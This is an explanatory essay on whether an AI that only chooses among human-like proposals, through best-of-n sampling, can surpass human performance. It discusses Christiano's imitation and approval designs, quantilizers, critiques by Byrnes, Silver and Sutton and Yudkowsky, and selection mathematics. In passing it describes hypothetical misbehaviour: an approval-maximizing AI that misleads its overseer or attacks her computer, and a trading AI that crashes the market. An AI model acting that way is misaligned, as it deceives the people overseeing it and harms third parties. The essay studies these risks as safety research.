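# Can an AI that only selects among human-like proposals exceed human performance?

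## What a selection-only system is, and what a ceiling would mean

In some proposals for safe artificial intelligence, a model generates options that a person might have produced, and a human, or a checker standing in for one, chooses among them. Suppose a city's water utility wants to lose less water through leaking pipes. A language model writes 100 plans of the kind an experienced engineer might write, and the chief engineer reads them and picks one. Her selection is the only thing pushing towards a better plan, because nobody trains the model on her choices and no search procedure reworks the winning plan until she likes it more. Researchers disagree about how good the results can get. If the plans are never much better than the best human plans, a utility that wants more will turn to another kind of AI, which may be less safe.

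A *selection-only system* draws candidate outputs from a model of human behaviour and returns one of them, with no other optimization. The *proposer* is the model that generates the candidates. The *selector* chooses among them, and may be a person, a learned scoring model, a suite of automatic tests or a vote. The *overseer* is the human, alone or with assistance, whose judgement the system should follow. In the water example the chief engineer is both overseer and selector, but the roles can be separate. A utility with a million plans to read would train a scoring model to predict her verdicts and use it as the selector.

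The usual way to automate the choice is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n candidates, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a higher number for better responses. The score may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and programming, correctness.

The proposer is typically a *base model*, a language model trained to predict text and so to continue a document roughly as its human author might have. Developers today usually go on to train it with *reinforcement learning* (RL), which changes the model's parameters so that outputs with higher reward become more likely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that best-of-n always samples from the base model, whereas RL samples from the model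 being trained, which changes during training. RL can therefore, in principle, produce a model that routinely gives outputs the base model would have given once in a billion attempts, a possibility that a selection-only system deliberately gives up.

### Why anyone would want one

The appeal of a selection-only system is easiest to see by comparing it with the two designs it falls between, imitation and approval-seeking. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, analysed both in a series of essays in the 2010s, which the website Arbital reproduces.

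A pure imitator predicts what a person would do and does that. Christiano's example in *Imitation and justification*, on Arbital, is a system that learns to predict human moves in the board game Go, then plays by sampling from its own predictions. In *Against mimicry* he calls such a system a "copycat" and says its main advantage is that it never does anything its user wouldn't do. This is the case for its safety, since it will not plot to seize power unless the user would have done so in its place.

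The same essay explains why he thought the copycat was seriously flawed. In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock them over in a way that looks almost exactly like her failures. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates her best by failing every time, because she never stacks the blocks that slowly. But she wants the robot to stack them, even if it takes ten seconds.

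An approval-seeking system avoids this trouble by ignoring resemblance. It estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano explains in *In defense of maximization* why this is dangerous. The top-rated action may owe its rating to a misunderstanding, to an argument that exploits human weaknesses, or, at the extreme, to an attack on the overseer's computer that begins the moment she opens the proposal. He did not think these problems fatal, partly because the overseer could enlist other AI systems to spot misunderstandings and raise objections, but he disliked building a machine that searches for such problems.

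Maximization causes similar trouble when the target is an outcome in the world. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a paper in which Jessica Taylor imagined a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does so regardless of whether it crashes the market. Her remedy, the quantilizer, ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a human trader, might take and picks at random from, say, the top tenth instead of taking the best one.

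Selection among human-like options is a compromise of this kind. Best-of-n can return a particular output only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in one draw. So if the proposer writes a disastrous plan once in a million attempts, a system that picks from 100 plans will return a disaster at most once in 10,000 uses on average, even if the selector picks a disaster whenever one appears. With n = 1 the system is a pure imitator. As n grows the bound loosens, and with unlimited samples the system returns whatever the selector scores highest among everything the proposer could write, which brings back the worries about maximization. The bound also depends on how often the proposer itself writes disasters, so the fact that a human engineer would rarely write one doesn't help if the proposer imitates the engineer poorly.

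Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) that algorithms which choose actions by reinforcement learning and search would tend, if they worked, to produce ruthless systems. He mostly exempts today's large language models because, he says, most of their ability still comes from imitation. Someone who accepts both claims has a reason to get as much as possible out of imitation before adding anything else.

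### Christiano's three-actor game

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* is Christiano's attempt to combine the two designs. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system, and Eva is a second AI system that acts as the evaluator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing an explanatory document, and Eva guesses who made which attempt. Arthur knows nothing about the task and is only trying to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always do the task properly.

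This last rule is new. Without it, the game is close to the generative adversarial framework, in which one network learns to produce examples that a second network cannot tell from real data. With it, the human also adapts to the machine. In the block-stacking case, Hugh would learn to stack slowly because Arthur can copy that and succeed, where before he could imitate only a failure. The game ends when Eva can no longer tell the two apart, Hugh can't succeed while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh. Eva therefore has to give Arthur feedback on his imitation and show Hugh which of his habits distinguish him from Arthur. Christiano notes that showing Hugh works only if he can understand what Eva has learned.

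The scheme is a training game, not a method that draws a batch of candidates and keeps the best one. In Christiano's version for everyday use, Arthur produces a single action and the system usually takes it. Occasionally, Hugh also produces an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva's guess about the pair becomes the training signal. The scheme resembles selection-only systems because no part of the game optimizes for results in the world, and all the effort to do the task well comes from Hugh's decisions about how to do it. Christiano expected the outcome to match only the "intersection" of what Hugh and Arthur can do, and so to need *bootstrapping*, the use of the system built so far to help oversee or train a stronger one.

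Stuart Armstrong suggested literal selection in the same period, in a two-line addition to his post *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (2015). (WBEs are whole brain emulations, software copies of a human brain.) Online users would submit answers to a question and the AI would pick the best. If the AI were switched off, a random answer would go out instead. Ryan Carey, in a comment, called this "multiple choice AI" and thought it the most obvious way to avoid unhumanlike behaviour, but noted that Christiano preferred his own more elaborate mixture. Eric Drexler later generalized this division of labour in *The Open Agency Model*. In his model, generative models produce diverse proposals, critics help select among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen action.

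### Three limits that people call a ceiling

Critics who say a selection-only system has a ceiling may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The *reach limit* comes from the proposer, because some outputs are too improbable for it to produce in any practical number of samples. If a single draw is good enough with probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws is good enough is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the proposer writes a particular plan one time in a hundred, 100 draws have a 63 per cent chance of including it. If it writes the plan one time in a million, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, and a disastrous plan that rare is just as unlikely to appear.

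Huang and colleagues formalise this as response coverage, C, which is the average number of draws needed to see an optimal answer, 1/p, averaged over all the prompts of interest. The chance that best-of-n misses is at most C/n, so with C = 50, 5,000 samples per prompt are enough to bring the failure rate to one per cent or below. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. They use a related measure of coverage, which is how often a better source of answers produces one that it is at least n times as likely to give as the model is. They add that a base model is unlikely to cover a task unless its training data already does. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so a proposer's *support*, the set of outputs to which it gives any probability above zero,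 matters less than one might expect. An output is out of reach when finding it would take too many draws.

Those results assume that the selector always recognizes a right answer. If it does, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one of its n samples is right, and researchers report that success rate as *pass@k*, where k is the number of samples. A selector that cannot tell a better candidate from a worse one faces the *recognition limit*. Christiano describes this limit for approval-seeking systems in *Approval directed agents*. The AI's decisions can be only as good as the lesser of its own ability and its human overseer's allows, because it acts only on what looks good to both. At chess, such a system plays the moves its overseer thinks are good rather than the moves that are good. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, imagines an AI inventing futuristic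 nanotechnology. It considers plans in terms its human supervisor has never met, so she cannot rate them.

Ignorance of that sort only wastes samples. A systematic error in the selector does more harm, because each extra candidate is another chance to draw one that the selector overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns for this reason that a larger n may increase the risk from a flawed reward model. More samples help against the reach limit but can make things worse at the recognition limit, so anyone who proposes to raise a ceiling by sampling more needs to know which limit applies.

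Training by imitation can't improve a model beyond perfect imitation. A base model learns by reducing the gap between its own distribution of text and the distribution its data came from. Chen and colleagues note that this gap should shrink towards zero as data, computing power and model size increase. Once it reaches zero, a sample from the model is only as good as a fresh sample from the human source, and further training of the same kind adds nothing. Christiano makes a similar point in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* about a 2004 scheme by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which learns from an expert's demonstrations and can never outperform the expert. He reports that many safety researchers had lost interest in imitation because it seemed unable to scale past the human level.

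That complaint is fair for a single output, but it needs further argument to apply to selection. If a perfect copy of the chief engineer writes 100 plans and a competent judge chooses among them, the result is the best of her 100 attempts. Most people's best attempt in a hundred is much better than their usual one.

### What counts as human level

"Human level" is also ambiguous. It can mean the level of a typical person, the best person in the field, or the best group of people with plenty of time, and the gaps between these are large. A system that writes better leak-reduction plans than the average engineer may still do worse than the best engineer, who may do worse than twenty specialists with a year and a budget.

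Claims about a ceiling tend to shift between levels of human performance because the proposer and the overseer often differ in ability. A base model learns from everybody who writes, so its typical sample is closer to ordinary work. Christiano's overseer, Hugh, is much more capable. The AI, Arthur, mostly predicts Hugh's rating without asking for it, so Christiano lets Hugh think about each decision for a very long time, with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. A ceiling at that level would match the best group of people given plenty of time, and many users would never notice it.

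Speed also complicates the comparison. An exact imitation of the chief engineer that runs a thousand times faster is equivalent to giving her a thousand times the hours. It will beat her to any deadline, but that doesn't show it can do anything a group of people with unlimited time could not. The demanding test of whether selection goes beyond humans is therefore whether the chosen plan is better than what the same reviewers would have written themselves, given the same time.

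### The two disputes

People disagree about whether the ceiling is near the human level. Some argue that it is, because a proposer trained on human work will almost never write something no human would write, and a human overseer could not recognize the merit of such a proposal anyway. Others argue that very large numbers of samples, reliable checking and help from other AI systems can produce results well beyond what any one person can achieve.

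The other dispute is whether a ceiling would make the scheme uncompetitive. It would if the *alignment tax* (the capability, money or time that a developer gives up by using a safer method) were more than developers will accept. A commenter under Byrnes's post on approval-directed agents was pessimistic, arguing that if you limit your AI to make it safer, someone will copy the design and remove the limit. Christiano hoped that imitation could use whatever abilities AI systems have if the human demonstrators themselves worked with AI, though he called that "a big open question".

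## Why selection might stop near the human level

Critics give four separate reasons to expect selection to stop near the human level, and answering one may not answer the others. The proposer may be unlikely to write ideas better than a human's, the overseer may be unable to judge such ideas, requiring proposals to look human may reduce performance, and a frozen model cannot learn.

### Ideas that nobody has had

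If the best way to cut leaks depends on an idea that no engineer would have had, that idea will almost never be in the chief engineer's 100 plans, and she can only choose from those plans.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue for a strong version of this view. They accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, they argue, lie outside present human understanding and so outside existing human data. They say an AI that learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's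 mechanics and one from 50 years ago quantum mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results.

If a perfect judge chose among ten thousand answers sampled from the Newtonian AI, it would return the best of them, but that answer would still be Newtonian because all ten thousand would use Newtonian reasoning.

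Such a system could in principle propose quantum mechanics, because nearly every string of text, including a correct derivation, has some small probability. The objection is really about how many attempts this would take. An unusual plan may depart from the training data in only one place, but a new theory departs from it in many, and the small probabilities multiply. If a derivation needs 20 unfamiliar steps, and the model takes each one time in ten once the earlier steps are in place, it will write the whole derivation about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A derivation with three such steps would turn up about once in a thousand attempts, often enough for repeated sampling to find it easily.

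So the reach limit is severe only for ideas far from anything in the data, and many ideas that look new are not. Byrnes, although a sceptic, makes this point in the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). His example is a pink fuzzy microphone that falls out of a helicopter into a football stadium full of bunnies. Anyone can make sense of this new scene because its parts are familiar. He thinks the same is true of programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do them by recombining what she already knew. A leak-reduction plan that borrows a sensor from the gas industry and a pricing rule from the electricity industry is also a new combination of familiar parts.

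Silver and Sutton's argument also has a gap, because a limit on what people have written is not a limit on what people could write. Nobody had written down quantum mechanics 300 years ago, yet people later worked it out. An exact imitation of a physicist would have new ideas about as often as she does. To show that imitation is limited to existing knowledge, a critic needs to explain why it would copy the results of discovery but not the ability to discover.

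### Candidates the overseer cannot judge

Even if a rare and valuable idea appears among the candidates, someone still has to pick it. In the nanotechnology example from Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, the AI wonders about exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is deliberate gibberish, so the reader, like the AI's supervisor, cannot tell whether the idea is worth exploring. A model that has learned to predict the supervisor's ratings is no better able to tell.

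Byrnes aims the example at a design in which a learned imitation of the supervisor, built into the AI's thinking, rates every plan the AI considers. He estimates that useful work would take billions or trillions of these ratings, since even one person considers several plans a second. The supervisor's ignorance does more harm in this design than it would if she judged the AI's actions afterward. A selection-only system falls between these two cases, because the overseer rates complete candidates rather than every thought behind them, but does so before anyone has tried them out.

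Silver and Sutton use the term "prejudgement" for cases where an expert decides whether an AI's action is good, or picks the best of several, without seeing the consequences. This closely matches selection among proposals. They say that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the AI can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues. They propose using grounded rewards, which come from the environment itself. For example, the reward could be based on exam results for a language tutor, or on measured carbon dioxide levels for a project to slow global warming.

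A person can supply a grounded reward by eating a cake and reporting whether she enjoyed it, whereas an expert who rates the recipe is judging the cake before anyone has tasted it. A selection-only system therefore has more room to exceed human performance than the word "impenetrable" suggests. A baker who bakes all 100 recipes and tastes the results can find, by selection alone, a cake whose recipe she would have rejected on paper. The recognition limit is most serious where trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. The chief engineer might test two plans in a few streets, but she can't test 100, and carrying out a nanotechnology plan to learn whether it is catastrophic would be too dangerous.

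A commenter on Byrnes's post about approval-directed agents suggested that the overseer could learn to judge an unfamiliar plan. The commenter argued that an AI isn't born with a concept like "plasma flux resonance". Either it built the concept from others closer to what the overseer understands, and can use those to explain it to her, or the concept is nonsense and she is right to reject the plan. The commenter would reward the AI for explanations that let the overseer rerun the experiments herself.

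How well an overseer can select among proposals depends on how long the proposals take to explain. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines Grog, a man from 30,000 BC, who is given a database of 1,000 textbooks and told to invent a cheaper laser rangefinder. Grog looks up a rule about safe viewing distances for pulsed lasers, but he needs someone to explain "laser", "pulsed" and nearly every other word, so he would have to study for years before he could start. Byrnes meant to show that access to facts is not the same as understanding. Grog would also make a poor overseer, because although he could judge a laser design after enough teaching, a developer can't wait years for each verdict.

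The recognition limit is also higher in some fields than in others. Another commenter wondered whether people as able as John von Neumann and Terence Tao go into mathematics because others can check the work there, which is much harder in philosophy or long-term strategy. Someone else replied that strategy has a clear test too, since people either reach their goals or fail to, and can rehearse their plans in tabletop exercises. The argument from recognition applies to an overseer who judges alone, in advance, and with the knowledge she already has. It applies much less to a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, because she can accept a proof she could never have found.

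### The price of looking human

Christiano expects his game with Hugh, Arthur and Eva to deliver at most the "intersection" of the human and the AI. He warns in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, that this intersection may be significantly weaker than either of them.

The intersection of two agents' abilities includes only the tasks that both can do in the same way. In Christiano's example, Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, though either could cross a room. In the game, Hugh walks across, and Eva learns that the one who walks is Hugh. Arthur can't pass for Hugh because he can't walk, and Hugh can't demonstrate crawling for him to copy. The game stops there, and the intersection of their abilities includes no way to cross the room.

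Christiano derives his formal definition by considering what would follow if training failed. Suppose Arthur never learns some task that Hugh always succeeds at. Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell the two players apart. Her rule for doing so divides all the ways of performing the task into a set she attributes to Hugh and a set she attributes to Arthur. Since training has stopped making progress, Hugh can't learn any method in Arthur's set, and Arthur can't learn any in Hugh's. Christiano therefore says that the intersection can do the task, relative to a particular Eva, if she cannot learn such a division.

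The intersection can therefore never do a task that Hugh cannot do at all, and its ceiling may be far below him. The ceiling also depends on what Eva sees. If she saw only that each player had reached the far wall, she couldn't tell the walker from the crawler, and crawling would be good enough. The developers would then get a more capable system by giving up part of what made human-like behaviour attractive, because nothing in the game would discourage Arthur from crossing the room in a way that Hugh would never use.

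Christiano was fairly hopeful. He reasoned that if the intersection can't do a task, then in an intuitive sense Arthur can't do it in a human-like way, so nobody should expect more from this kind of scheme. He wanted bootstrapping to raise the system from the intersection to Arthur's full ability, though he was less certain that it would work here than for ordinary approval-directed agents. He also expected Hugh to use AI assistants, which would widen the range of methods Hugh could demonstrate.

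Only part of this applies to selection. Hugh would have to be able to write the winning plan himself, but the chief engineer only has to prefer it to the others. A proposer that imitates engineers still performs worse than it could whenever the AI's own best method isn't a human one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in a 2018 critique of Christiano's programme that exact imitation is harder than superior performance. MIRI published the critique with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky thought it would be harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar couldn't tell from that of Shusaku, the nineteenth-century master, than to build one that beats him. Similarly, a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. He reasoned that an AI that could imitate a person exactly would need all of that person's abilities in addition to its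 own, so its builders would already have something more powerful than the person. Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation.

Real proposers are therefore inexact copies, and Yudkowsky worried about their safety as well as their ability. An imitation that is only good enough to fool a human reader may differ from human work in any way the reader can't detect. In *Against mimicry*, also on Arbital, Christiano wrote that when a system can't imitate its target exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates that target. He wrote that the most obvious repair is to fall back on maximization, which he thought was the only response anyone really understood.

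### What a frozen model cannot learn

A perfect imitation of a physicist would have her new ideas as well as her old ones. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that developers can't get such a copy by imitation learning, because a physicist changes as she works. By continual learning he means that a system has a way of choosing its next action and a rule for permanently changing its own parameters so that it acts better later, which is more than remembering new facts. His examples are a program that learned to play Atari games in 2013, the board-game program AlphaZero, and the human brain over a lifetime.

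Byrnes asks the reader to imagine training a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the moves of another network while that network learns the Atari game Breakout. The player starts with random parameters and improves over a million rounds of training. Developers then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play by making the moves it predicts. If the original player kept running for another ten million moves, it would continue to improve. Byrnes doesn't believe the transformer would, and certainly not to the point of playing in ways it had never seen.

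His reason is that the player improved by rewriting its own parameters millions of times, and the transformer has to reproduce the effect of those changes using only the temporary activity inside a network whose parameters no longer change. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would search through every possible program, find the player's learning algorithm, and run it. Training a transformer searches only the much smaller set of things a transformer can compute with fixed parameters, and it ends at whichever of these comes closest to the player's behavior.

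Byrnes thinks people are beyond the reach of imitation for the same reason. A language model can imitate Joe before or after he spends a month studying category theory, but it can't imitate how he learns during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a field that nobody has written about. He says human geniuses sealed in a data centre for a century would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He expects nothing comparable from frozen language models sealed in the same way, though he allows that future models might match what the geniuses could do in a minute.

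Selection may not produce new ideas because no attempt builds on what was learned in another. A million draws from an imitation of the chief engineer are a million attempts by the engineer with her current knowledge. Selection returns one of these plans and leaves the proposer unchanged. If finding the solution would take her five years of study, extra draws don't help.

Several commenters objected that a language model can accumulate knowledge without changing its parameters, because it reads what it has already written. For example, it can leave itself a note about where to look the next time a bug appears. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text and then show the model linear algebra textbooks. Every sentence relates one unknown term to another, and the model has only the same fixed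 parameters and limited number of processing steps to interpret the page before each new word. It therefore can't understand the textbooks or any notes it writes about them. A student could come to understand them because weeks of study would change her brain.

Byrnes's critics replied that a model might learn to write notes suited to its own way of reading, and that most AI research doesn't require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides are making predictions.

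The commenters offered only thin experimental evidence. One cited a model that seemed to have learned how to learn by imitating another program's training history, then conceded that he had misread a graph. Byrnes compared that model to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game and then wins on his second try. That person has learned how to beat the opponent, but not how to learn. Byrnes suggested that a fair test would end the training history while the teacher was still improving and see whether the student kept improving. Another commenter described a small network with a memory that had imitated a standard strategy for choosing between slot machines. It trained on runs of 50 plays and kept learning up to the hundredth. That result is evidence against Byrnes's view, but the task is tiny.

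To support his doubts, Byrnes cites two earlier critics, Yudkowsky and John Wentworth. Both were criticizing plans to combine many imitations of a person, not plans to choose among them. In the exchange on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky imagined copies of an agent that run for at most a day. The agent starts the day knowing only arithmetic and is bright enough to understand algebra by the end. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He picked it because no everyday metaphor would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to design anything with it. The copies might still carry out the steps of a cleverer program, as clerks with pencils could carry out a computer's, but they would not know what the program was for.

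The one-day limit mattered to Yudkowsky's argument, and he granted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things. He understood the limit to come from Christiano's training method, because nobody could collect enough examples if each lasted a month. Christiano replied that people working in short stretches would eventually converge on good enough answers, and he wanted to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks. A selection-only system is more limited than the arrangement they were debating, because its copies can't pass notes to each other.

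Wentworth accepts that people can split some problems into small jobs, as an assembly line does. But he thinks people are bad at finding good ways to divide a problem that nobody has divided before, and that large organizations fail mainly because information doesn't travel well between their parts, even when everyone means well. His objection counts against trying to raise the limit on performance by giving each of many imitators a piece of the problem. It has little bearing on best-of-n, where every candidate comes from one imitator that attempts the whole problem.

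One commenter under Byrnes's post on approval-directed agents suspects that Yudkowsky's argument proves too much, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. But OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so this success doesn't show what imitation and selection could do alone.

Silver and Sutton reach a conclusion like Byrnes's from an argument about training data. They argue that any fixed procedure for generating it will soon fall behind a system that keeps improving, so the data must come from the system's own experience. Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a program that checks proofs, and became the first program to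 reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also mention AlphaZero's new strategies in chess and Go. These cases show that learning from experience works well where a computer can check the answer or score the game. They don't show that selection would have failed there, because the same proof checker could pick out every correct proof from the samples of a model that never learns. They also don't show how many samples that would take.

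## Why selection might go well past the human level

Selection might go well past the human level because a machine can make far more attempts than a person. If each draw has a small probability p of being good enough and the selector is perfect, the chance of success after n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches about 95 per cent after 3/p draws. An engineer who would have a brilliant idea once in 10,000 attempts will probably never have it, because nobody drafts the same plan 10,000 times. A model of her would need about 30,000 drafts for a 95 per cent chance of producing the idea, which would cost $3,000 at ten cents a draft. Programming contests come close to having a perfect selector, since test suites can check the answers.

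The quality of most work varies by degree, so it also matters how good the best draft is. If quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of 100 drafts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Suppose the chief engineer's plans save 10 per cent of the leaking water on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Her best plan in 100 would save about 15 per cent on average, and her best in a million just under 20. Going from 100 plans to a million adds slightly less than the five points gained from the first 100.

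*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on making best-of-n more cautious, includes a proof that limits how much any selection rule can gain. When quality is normally distributed, the winner of n draws beats the mean by at most √(2 log n) standard deviations on average, where log is the natural logarithm. This limit is 3.0 standard deviations for 100 draws and 5.3 for a million.

### Whose work the draws model

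If the proposer models one person, the standard deviation measures how much her attempts vary. Selection helps a steady engineer little, since her thousandth plan looks much like her first, but it helps an erratic one a lot. In both cases, selecting from a million proposals gives the best plan she would write in a million attempts.

If the proposer models a whole population, the spread of its proposals also includes the differences between people. Suppose a profession has 10,000 engineers whose skill varies with a standard deviation of one unit, and each engineer's plans vary around her usual level by the same amount. The best engineer usually works about 3.9 units above the profession's average, and the best of 100 of her plans reaches about 6.4. A proposer that imitates a random engineer each time produces plans with a standard deviation of about 1.4 units, so the best of a million of its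 plans reaches about 6.9, only slightly above the top engineer's best of 100.

The gain is much larger if a developer can get the proposer to imitate the top engineer in particular. The best of a million samples then reaches about 8.7, well above anything the profession would produce if every member wrote a hundred plans. All this requires an accurate imitation and a selector that can tell a plan at 8.7 from one at 6.9.

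The chance of winning a head-to-head contest doesn't depend on the bell curve. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best of n draws beats one fresh draw from the same proposer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best and best-of-n holds n of them. The same reasoning applies when a person gets several tries. If she writes 10 plans in the time that an exact model of her writes 1,000, and both keep their best, the model wins about 99 per cent of the time, though often by a small margin.

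How large the margin gets depends on how common extreme results are. A utility can't save more water than it loses, so the best plan approaches a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. In some other fields, a few results are worth far more than all the rest. If the chance of exceeding a quality x falls as 1/x², taking a hundred times as many samples makes the best result about ten times as good. The case for going well past the human level is therefore stronger in a field like drug discovery than in fixing pipes, if someone can identify the best proposal.

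### How far selection departs from the proposer

Researchers use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* to measure how much selection changes a system's behaviour. Each output has a ratio, which is the probability that the selecting system produces it divided by the probability that the proposer alone does. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the selecting system's outputs, and it is zero when the two systems behave identically.

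For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. A formula in Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, shows where this bound comes from. An output that ranks above a fraction q of the proposer's outputs becomes n × qⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because the other n − 1 draws must all rank below it. At the top, where q is 1, this factor is n and its logarithm is log n. Winners usually rank slightly below the top, and averaging the logarithm over them subtracts (n − 1)/n, which is nearly one when n is large.

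The bound on the divergence is 3.6 for 100 samples, 8.2 for 10,000 and 12.8 for a million, so each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3. Forcing the proposer to use a word it would choose only once in 370,000 times at that point also causes a divergence of 12.8. By this measure, the best of a million reports is no further from the proposer's ordinary reports than a report with that one word forced into it, however long the reports are.

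Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed with a simple example that it can greatly overestimate the divergence. Suppose a model gives only two outputs, equally often, and one is better. Best-of-10 returns the better one 99.9 per cent of the time. The formula gives a divergence of 1.4, but the true value is about 0.69 and never exceeds log 2, however many samples the system draws.

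Gui and colleagues also compared best-of-n with every method that makes outputs likelier in proportion to some increasing function of their reward, a class that includes the usual target of reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the same departure from the proposer, measured by KL divergence, best-of-n's win rate against the unmodified proposer is less than one percentage point below that of the best of these methods.

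This slow growth supports the optimist's case, because a system can beat its proposer 99 times in 100 while remaining close to it. But it also supports the sceptic's case, because it limits how far one round of selection can go. A derivation that the proposer writes once in 10²⁰ attempts lies about 46 units away by the same measure, and a single round would need something like 10²⁰ samples to produce it reliably. A system could go further by retraining the proposer on selected outputs and selecting again, or by selecting more often within a single task.

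### Choosing at every step

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the proposer does each one well half the time. If the system samples whole attempts, all 100 steps go well in about one of every 10³⁰ attempts. If eight billion people had each made one attempt every second since the Big Bang, probably none of them would have succeeded.

Now suppose the system draws 10 candidates for each step and keeps the best before moving on to the next. A step fails only if all 10 are bad, which happens with probability 1 in 1,024. The chance that all 100 steps go well is (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰, or about 91 per cent. The system has written 1,000 steps, as many as in ten whole attempts.

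With 5 candidates per step, the task succeeds about 4 per cent of the time, and with 20 it almost never fails. The KL divergence also adds up across steps, reaching nearly 70 with 10 candidates per step, while choosing the best of ten whole attempts gives at most 1.4. Beirami and colleagues extend their bound to this kind of selection, which they call blockwise best-of-n.

The proposer takes each step of the result half the time, so no single step would look unusual. Yet the whole may be unlike anything a human has done, because no human gets all hundred steps right. The same method helps with the derivation that needs 20 unfamiliar steps, each of which the model takes one time in ten. With 50 candidates at every step, the system writes 1,000 steps in total and completes the derivation about 90 per cent of the time.

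Choosing at every step also partly answers the objection that attempts don't build on one another. Each new step starts from the best work so far, as a colleague's contribution would. Byrnes's objection about frozen models still applies, because the proposer's parameters don't change.

All of this requires a selector that can judge single steps. If it picks a good step 99 per cent of the time when one is available, the whole task succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, the task succeeds about once in 40,000 attempts. Judging a step is often harder than judging a finished product. The chief engineer can compare two complete plans by their cost and predicted savings, but she may not know whether the third decision in a half-written plan was good until she sees where it leads. A program that checks proofs only partly solves this, because it also accepts correct steps that don't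 help complete the proof. One response is to train a model to predict from a partial answer how good the finished answer will be. Mudgal and colleagues, whose work Beirami and colleagues build on, did this to choose among blocks of text.

Stepwise selection also weakens the safety guarantee that made selection attractive. A system that picks from 100 complete plans makes no plan more than 100 times likelier than the proposer would, but one that picks the best of 10 options at each of 100 steps can make a particular plan up to 10¹⁰⁰ times likelier, so the guarantee is worthless for whole plans. Each single step is still at most 10 times likelier than the proposer would make it at that point. This limit helps if a disaster requires one bizarre step, but not if a hundred ordinary steps add up to something harmful.

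### Whether the proposer is limited to human ability

The arithmetic so far assumes that the proposer's samples are only as good as human work. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky disputed the reasoning behind this assumption, which is that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. (GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models, but he uses the name for any model that learns by predicting text.)

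He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor the product, which is extremely hard for large numbers. So a predictor may need more ability than the author whose text it predicts.

His other examples are less artificial. To predict the results section of a scientific paper perfectly, a model would have to know how the experiment would turn out. News reports describe events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Authors may also spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a small, fixed amount of computation per word. In each case, training continues to reward improvement after the model has passed human ability.

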